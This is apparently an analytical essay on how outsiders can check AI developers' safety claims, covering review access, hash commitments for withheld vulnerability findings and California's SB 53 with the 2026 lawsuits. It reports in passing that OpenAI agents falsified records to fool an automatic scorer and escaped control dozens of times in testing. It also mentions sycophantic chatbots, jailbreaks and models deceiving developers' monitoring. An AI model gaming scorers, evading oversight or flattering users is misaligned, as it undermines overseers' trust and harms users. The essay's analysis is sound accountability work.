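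Financial ties to Anthropic seem a minor problem in METR's case. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and *Bot Mutiny* reports that METR took no payment for the November study, though it did use Anthropic's models for free. METR acknowledges that several AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. But METR's *Updates* also records about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay to use the models. Access to Anthropic's internal data seems the larger problem, because only Anthropic can grant it, and a reviewer that hopes to get it again has a reason to be polite.

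A reviewer's access limits the kinds of mistake it can find. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can spot a weak argument, but would need the survey data to find a miscounted answer, and would probably need to test the system itself to find a classifier that isn't running. According to Brinsa, even in November METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed are one way to summarize such limits for readers.

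A company's power to cut material from a review matters less if the reviewer can disclose the cuts, as METR did here and the Hugging Face investigators did at OpenAI. If the reviewer can't do so, readers can't tell a complete review from one whose most damaging findings were removed, and they can rely much less on good answers to the other questions.

When a company publishes a review without its terms, readers should take that as a bad sign. The company knows the terms and could print them in a paragraph without helping any attacker or competitor, so it most likely left them out because they would make the review look worse.

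## Discoveries announced but withheld: how to make a secret claim checkable

When Anthropic cut METR's study, readers still got some of the evidence and a description of what was missing. They got much less from the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a month later, on 5 December. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods published by the US standards agency NIST that are meant to resist quantum computers.

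The secrecy is reasonable because a usable attack on everyday encryption would help criminals and spies long before everyone could switch to a replacement. But the claim is also excellent advertising for the models, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for just over two weeks at the time.

### Why the statement was more than cheap talk

The two companies are rivals, and either could have gained by exposing an unfounded claim by the other, so a joint claim is more believable than a claim by one of them. But outsiders have only the companies' word that they worked separately, and would need the withheld dates to check whether one had heard of the other's result first. It is also unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses.

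The companies told the US government before they told the public. To invent a discovery, they would have had to fool the National Security Agency (NSA), which employs mathematicians to break codes. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said that "American SI [super intelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use. If the NSA would publicly back 80% of real discoveries of this size and 2% of false claims, its backing has a likelihood ratio of 40, and a sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 4 should now be about 91% confident that the companies found something.

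According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The US had briefed the agency. If British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, their confirmation is strong additional evidence, but if they relied on the American account, it adds little to the NSA's.

Finally, both companies moved up their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. That will take a lot of engineers' time, which a company with nothing to fear would rather spend on something else. But a company that was only following the NSA's advice would do the same, so this is the weakest of the four signs. Outsiders will be able to check the switch on a company's website, where anyone who connects can see which kind of encryption the connection uses, but not on its internal systems.

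Together these signs make it hard to doubt that the companies found something real, but they are much weaker evidence of how serious it is. The public couldn't check which algorithms are weak, how much computing power an attack would need, or whether there really was no immediate threat. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be right, since spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, which matters more for state secrets than for online shopping, but readers had to guess at that explanation. People who own bitcoin, whose signatures depend on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves, couldn't tell from the statement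 whether it concerned them.

### How a hash commitment works

The companies could have made their claim easier to check later without revealing anything now, by publishing a hash commitment.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text, however long, into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the function is a good one, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find two texts with the same code. A company can use it like this:

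1. The company writes out its claim in full, for example which algorithm is weak and what an attack would cost.
2. It adds a long string of random characters.
3. It publishes the hash of the whole text, with a date, somewhere it can't quietly edit.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the text and the random characters.
5. Anyone can run the same function on them and see whether the code matches.

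The random characters prevent guessing. If the text were only "The weak algorithm is" followed by one of fifty names, an outsider could hash all fifty sentences in an instant and see which one matched. If the company adds 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, every sentence has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions. A computer testing a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

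A match proves that the text existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is true or complete, because a company can hash any text. It also doesn't establish any earlier date, such as when the company made the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but a hash from 5 December could not have confirmed that. They would have needed to publish one on the day of the discovery.

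(The method is itself cryptography, so it would fail if someone broke the hash function. But the post-quantum standards rely partly on a family of hash functions called SHA-3, and the companies say that those standards are unaffected.)

### The four hashes OpenAI could have published

Yudkowsky suggested this method in December 2022, during the argument over whether ChatGPT's jailbreaks had surprised OpenAI. He thought OpenAI could have launched the chatbot with hashes of the top four attacks it already knew and a prediction that people on Twitter would find them within a day. It would then have revealed the texts and its own results, unless the public's results were much worse than it had expected. That exception is a weakness because it would let the company keep its texts secret when its forecast had failed.

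Suppose OpenAI had done this without the exception. Outsiders find ten attacks on the first day, OpenAI opens its four texts, and three of them match attacks on the public list. This would show that the jailbreaks had not taken OpenAI completely by surprise, because it had described three of the ten in advance. The fourth text would describe an attack that the public had missed, so OpenAI would want to fix that vulnerability before opening the text.

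OpenAI might not have known about the seven remaining public attacks, or it might have left them out because it had promised only its top four. With four hashes, it could not have proved that it knew more than four of the ten.

Committing to every known attack would be more informative. If OpenAI had known of only four, the other seven would all have been surprises. The overlap could also be used in the capture-recapture calculation to estimate a total of 4 × 10 / 3, or about 13 attacks, of which OpenAI and the public together knew 11. The real total would probably be higher, since both sides tend to find the obvious attacks first.

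The texts also have to be specific. A text containing only "role-play can get past the refusals" would match a large share of what users found in 2022. A useful text would include a working prompt and the answer it produced, so that readers could judge whether it matches what users found.

### Revealing only the lucky ones

Because a hash hides its text, a company can prepare several stories and later reveal the one that turned out to be right.

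Suppose a company wants to look as though it foresaw how a launch would go. It picks four yes-or-no questions about the launch, such as whether users will get past the model's refusals within a day, which gives 16 possible sets of answers. The company writes a confident forecast for each set and publishes the 16 hashes in 16 obscure places. After the launch, it reveals the forecast that came true and never mentions the other 15. Anyone can confirm that the hash matches, but the match isn't evidence of foresight, because one of the 16 forecasts had to be right. If the company had published only one forecast, a guess would have had a 1 in 16 chance of being right, assuming each answer was equally likely to be yes or no.

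The company can rule out this trick by stating at the start how many hashes there are and when it will open them. If it says it has made four commitments and will open them all on 1 March, it has to show its wrong forecasts along with the right ones. Readers can treat any hash still unopened on 2 March as bad news, because they know how many facts the company is holding, as Milgrom's argument about silence requires. They should also ignore any hash the company claims only after the event. A simpler method is to put the whole list into one text with one hash, so that the company must reveal the whole list to prove any item on it.

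### Fifteen hashes for Mythos Preview

Anthropic used the method in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of apparently serious flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so the researchers described only a few in detail.

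They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published 15 hashes of reports and working exploits. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected developer. They also admitted the method's main limitation, which is that the hashed files "could be empty".

A copy of the post on Anthropic's main website, dated 17 July, still listed all 15 hashes, with no sign that the company had opened any. Outsiders can't tell whether any document was overdue, because the 135 days run from each report to a developer and the post doesn't give those dates. If Anthropic had reported every flaw by the day of the post, the last deadline would have been no later than 20 August. There seems to be no public count of how many hashes it has opened since.

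One hash is harder to excuse. It covers a flaw in a cryptography library that became public on the morning of the post, yet the hash was still on the list 101 days later.

### The larger ledger

In May, Anthropic started a public ledger with a separate hash for each finding. At launch, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries, and the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 fixes.

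Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a document giving the flaw's location, severity, description and steps to reproduce it. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document and anyone can recompute the hash. The original 15 hashes in the April post can't be looked up directly in the ledger, because the two use different versions of SHA-3, which produce different hashes for the same text.

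The dashboard does not show how many commitments Anthropic has opened. The best outside count comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck. In September he found 2,736 entries in the ledger, of which 202, or about 7%, showed a fixed flaw in a named project. Anthropic names a project there only when it reveals the finding, so it had opened roughly 202 commitments by then. Most of the others were still waiting for a fix or for publication.

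Anthropic was slow to start revealing the findings it had withheld. In June, Garrity counted only 27 fixed findings in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and ten others that had passed the company's 90-day deadline without being revealed. It's hard to say whether that broke a promise, because Anthropic's policy also mentions a 45-day wait after a fix, 14-day extensions and wider exceptions, so several dates could apply.

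The ledger has one good protection against revealing only the texts that turned out right. Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can count those whose texts it hasn't revealed. But it can withdraw an entry, and if it does so before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash, the commitment date and the withdrawn status. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, more than the number of fixed ones. Many may be harmless, because a finding can turn out to be a known bug, and any edit to the description produces a new hash and a new entry, but outsiders couldn't distinguish these cases from false alarms.

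Anthropic says the "date committed" in its ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Only a saved copy of the ledger proves when a hash was on it.

These commitments also concern flaws in other people's software. Yudkowsky had wanted a developer to commit in advance to weaknesses in its own product, which a company would be much less keen to prove.

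### What security does not excuse

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who works on AI, told Mashable that Anthropic had left out facts needed to assess its claims about Mythos Preview, including how many of the model's findings were false alarms, how it compared with existing security tools and how much human review the work had needed. She said Anthropic could portray its decision not to release the model as good for the public, but that she thought the decision "obscures even experts’ abilities to validate their claims". She also questioned whether the company was trying to attract investment.

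Anthropic had a strong reason to restrict Mythos Preview. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times in a test, and an earlier model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, which could start fixing their software before attackers had anything similar.

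But that reason doesn't justify withholding the figures Khlaaf asked for, since none of them would help an attacker. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post, similarly complains that the model's 244-page system card gives neither a count of newly discovered flaws nor a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's April post did report that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure is useful, but it measures agreement on severity rather than the number of new flaws or the rate of false alarms. Publishing hashes wouldn't have met Khlaaf's request either, because a company can hash a file full of false alarms as easily as a real discovery.

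The dashboard has since supplied part of what was missing. Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94%. Anthropic engaged those firms, however, and the people who maintain the software have been less impressed. Where both had rated a finding, Garrity found, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability. (VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the counts from the public ledger.)

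### A checkable version of the December statement

Outsiders can check some discoveries immediately. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks in July, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, so experts have to check that the proof is correct and that it proves the right statement.

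A company could demonstrate an attack like the first without sharing the code. An outsider would create a key and choose a message, and the company would return a forged signature. But this would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it wouldn't work if the attack were too slow to carry out.

Hashes would have suited the December discoveries better. Each company could have published separate hashes of two texts, one naming the algorithms, the estimated cost of an attack and the date of discovery, and the other describing the method. It could then have released the first text once most of the internet had switched, and kept the second secret for as long as old recorded messages were worth decrypting. If the companies had also given the NSA and the British agency both texts and the random characters, officials could have confirmed that the hashes matched the documents they had read.

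In December, the public would still have had to trust those officials about the mathematics. Later, it could have compared the companies' private estimate of the danger with their public assurance that there was no immediate threat. The companies may have been reluctant to set a date for opening the texts because nobody knows how long the switch will take. They could still have set a date for the first text and promised to explain any postponement publicly.

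## Safety statements that carry legal liability: California's SB 53 and the 2026 actions against developers

A hash commitment proves that a company hasn't changed its text, but the company loses nothing if the text is false. A law can penalize false statements and force the company to hand over the records behind them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. That year, federal and state officials also began using much older laws against deceptive business practices to challenge AI developers' safety claims.

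### Who has to publish, and what

The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, such a model. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

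SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models that only its own staff use. The act lets the company decide what the framework says about each subject. It sets no capability threshold and requires no outside test.

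When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the same information meets this requirement.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control. If a chatbot flatters people into giving up their medication in separate incidents, the harm falls outside the definition, however many people are affected.

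The computing threshold may exclude more models than the legislature expected. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If California's way of counting gives the same result, those models aren't frontier models, and the duties to publish a report at release and to report incidents don't apply to them, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train the models, so they could not have worked out which ones the act covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and it must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify who is covered.

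### What the public sees and what only officials see

| What the company produces | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report on a new frontier model | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
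| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The state's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report containing only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. That could show whether the industry is having more accidents, but not whether a particular company is careful.

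One argument for this secrecy is that companies will probably report more readily if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read the reports. Officials can also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. But the public has to trust that the office understands what it receives and acts on it.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Trade secrets remain a very broad ground for redaction. The five-year rule is useful because an investigator who later doubts a redaction should have an unredacted version to demand.

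SB 53's threshold for reporting is high enough that OpenAI may not have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, even though it involved hundreds of agents. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and there is no sign that the attack caused any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records to fool an automatic scorer. A prosecutor could argue that this deceived the developer's monitoring, but a defence lawyer could reply that a scorer only marks a test. If the attack was reportable, the public cannot look up whether OpenAI filed the report on time.

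### False statements and the people who could expose them

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A literally true statement can still violate these rules if it is materially misleading.

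The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception might apply to Anthropic's "very low" rating for biological risk in February, made while a filter had been off for months. Anthropic's staff seem to have believed the rating, but whether that belief was reasonable would depend on how much checking a careful company does before publishing such a rating. No court has had to decide that yet.

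A large developer that breaks the act, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act also bars frontier developers below the revenue line from lying about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them, so they face no fine under the act for doing so.

The attorney general must learn of a violation before enforcing the act against a developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

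That makes employees important, and the act forbids retaliation against staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. A worker who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

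SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a safeguard is off doesn't clearly qualify, though California's general whistleblower law may help. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to the press, so it wouldn't have covered the OpenAI employees who told reporters about the Slack channel on sycophancy. Their subject would have excluded them too, because sycophancy isn't a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

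### The first year

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

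OpenAI may well have been describing its real intention, but the duty to comply does little to constrain a company that can resolve ambiguities in its own framework in its favour after the release. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. As of early December, there seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint and no public penalty under the act.

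Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the act into practice, describe its logic as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the power to check their claims. They expect the choices California makes now to shape its oversight for years, and say it still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. (One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the group knows both sides of the arrangement and has ties to both.)

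The federal government has threatened state AI laws but has not so far overturned SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to address laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". In 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict. SB 53 is a poor target for that argument because it regulates what a company publishes about its precautions, not how a model answers. Congress could still pass a law that overrides SB 53. SB 53 also lets California accept reports made under a federal scheme at least as strict as its own.

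New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send regulators a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, though the public may see only summaries. They have two days to report the most urgent incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company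 with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### Older laws, broader cases

Most of the legal pressure in 2026 came from consumer protection laws, which predate AI by decades and apply to consumer products generally. A company breaks these laws if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, and in many states officials don't have to prove that it meant to.

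On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites reports that the agency was looking at "unfair or deceptive acts" and planned to ask METR, the outside reviewer, for information. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) covers the subpoenas that followed in October. The FTC has not named the statements it is examining. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order, so its power to demand documents may matter more at this stage. But a company that expects investigators to read a reviewer's files may show the reviewer less.

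The states have been more specific. Florida sued first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's page on parental controls and begins its argument with "Not so". According to PPC Land, the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. It is also suing Sam Altman personally.

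Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI could foresee these harms, as well as the harm from agents that escape, but misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

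*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before then. A later improvement doesn't make an earlier assurance true, but it would help OpenAI's defence if it warned users about the remaining faults, and courts will have to look at what it told people at the time. A claim that testing was "adequate" is also hard to prove false without a standard for adequacy.

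The suits themselves are modest evidence against OpenAI, because attorneys general are politicians, seven of these eight are Republicans, and the allegations are one side's account. The documents and testimony from the cases could be much stronger evidence, whichever side they favour.

California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July the company had told the public that it knew of no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be accurate if the other incidents were minor or if OpenAI discovered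 them later, but someone who read only the July statement would probably not have guessed that there were so many.

The best argument for legal powers is that the attorney general could ask about every incident. The investigators who were invited to examine OpenAI's records for six days had agreed to study only one, so their work did not give the public that number.

But he didn't get everything he asked for. California describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can order the company to produce more, but that may take months or years, and a model can be obsolete by then. The complaint is also partisan, and in it California dismisses OpenAI's own statements about the attack as "self-serving".

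The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That was a sensible choice because the unfair competition law covers misleading statements to consumers without requiring a risk of 50 casualties. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up quickly for a company with millions of users, and the state can also use it to sue over breaches of other laws. The nuisance claim lets the state ask for an order to stop the dangerous practice, whatever OpenAI said about it.

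### What a lie would cost

Suppose a large developer finds that a safeguard has failed its test. Admitting this would delay a release and cost $20 million in profit. The company could instead publish a false statement that the safeguard passed. If the attorney general has a 10% chance of discovering and proving the lie, and a court imposes the maximum penalty, the expected cost is:

0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

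Suppose a company can gain $20 million by lying about safety, with a 10% chance of being caught and penalized $1 million. Its expected penalty is $100,000, so the gain is 200 times as large. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would pay only $1 million. To deter the lie with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million.

The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court treated the same false claim in 30 documents as 30 violations, the maximum would be $30 million and the expected cost $3 million, which is still too little to deter the lie. But a proven lie about safety would also bring other lawsuits and drive away customers. If those consequences cost $500 million, they would add $50 million to the expected cost, and the lie would no longer be profitable. Meta's $18 billion child safety settlement with the states in August suggests that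 such sums are realistic. So an SB 53 penalty may be valuable mainly because an official finding helps others with claims against the company.

Legal liability makes a safety statement much more believable only if it deters a good share of the companies that would otherwise lie. Suppose that 95% of companies with a working safeguard would announce that it had passed testing. Without any liability, 90% of companies with a failed safeguard would announce the same, so the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. If SB 53's penalty alone lowers that 90% to 85%, the ratio rises only to 1.12. If the risk of larger lawsuits lowers it to 45%, the ratio is 2.1, and a reader who started at 50% should be about 68% confident that the safeguard works.

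Legal liability also can't deter honest mistakes. A company that sincerely believes its filter is running will say so whatever the penalty, although the threat of a lawsuit might lead it to check first.

### Statements to investors

A company risks far more money when it sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material false statement or an omission that makes it misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive anyone. If a company sold 500 million shares and a hidden safety failure pushed their value $10 below the offering price, the claims could reach $5 billion, or 5,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The company can reduce this amount by showing something else caused the fall. Buyers have no loss to claim under this provision while the shares are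 worth more than the offering price.

The law is more lenient toward opinions such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". In the 2015 *Omnicare* case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect. An investor might have grounds for complaint if a company disclosed that the risk from automated research was "very low" but not that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

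Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about a danger, because a company that has disclosed it is harder to sue for hiding it. In its August report, Anthropic said it had "not yet" met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It later told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which gave a better idea of how close the company thought it was. Some of the change may reflect progress in the three months between the two statements, but a company selling shares also had a strong legal reason to mention the possibility.

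Such warnings are generally weak evidence of how careful a company is, because lawyers fill prospectuses with things that "may" happen, and careful and careless companies print many of the same sentences. A warning is better evidence when it names a particular threshold, as Anthropic's did. It can also mislead if the company describes something as possible when it knows it has already happened.

OpenAI faces similar incentives. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company over user safety as it prepared to go public. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

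### Why lawyers prefer vague promises

Liability gives companies a reason to make their safety promises vague. SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to follow its own framework, so each precise promise creates another way to break the law. A lawyer who reads "we will test every model for biological risk each month" will probably suggest "we regularly assess relevant risks", because a breach of that is harder to prove. Consumer law also encourages vagueness, because courts often dismiss vague boasts about quality as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. OpenAI's assurances about isolated test environments and monitoring were concrete enough for California to challenge them.

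Companies can also put their legal duties and their ambitions in separate documents. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. One benefit is that a company can keep promising more than the law requires without risking a penalty each time it falls short. But outsiders need to check which document contains a promise before they treat it as enforceable. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk should still apply to both documents.

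Liability can also deter honest companies from claiming success, which can cancel the benefit of deterring dishonest ones. In the example above, large lawsuits cut the share of companies with failed safeguards that would claim success from 90% to 45%. If lawyers also talk half of the companies with working safeguards out of making the claim, their share falls from 95% to 47.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 47.5/45, or about 1.06, the same as before the lawsuits, so readers would see fewer claims and have no more reason to believe them.

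The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, were already vague, so it is hard to tell how much vagueness the law has caused. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) finds that developers still publish little about how they would contain a model that escaped their control. It contrasts them with hosting and payment companies, which must follow incident-response rules with fixed deadlines and yearly tests.

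A company's lawyers can't weaken a deadline set by law, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting many leaks of personal data under Europe's data protection law. SB 53 also sets deadlines for incident reports and changes to frameworks, but it lets each company decide how precisely to describe its tests, thresholds and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in those frameworks among the questions California has to settle as it implements the act.
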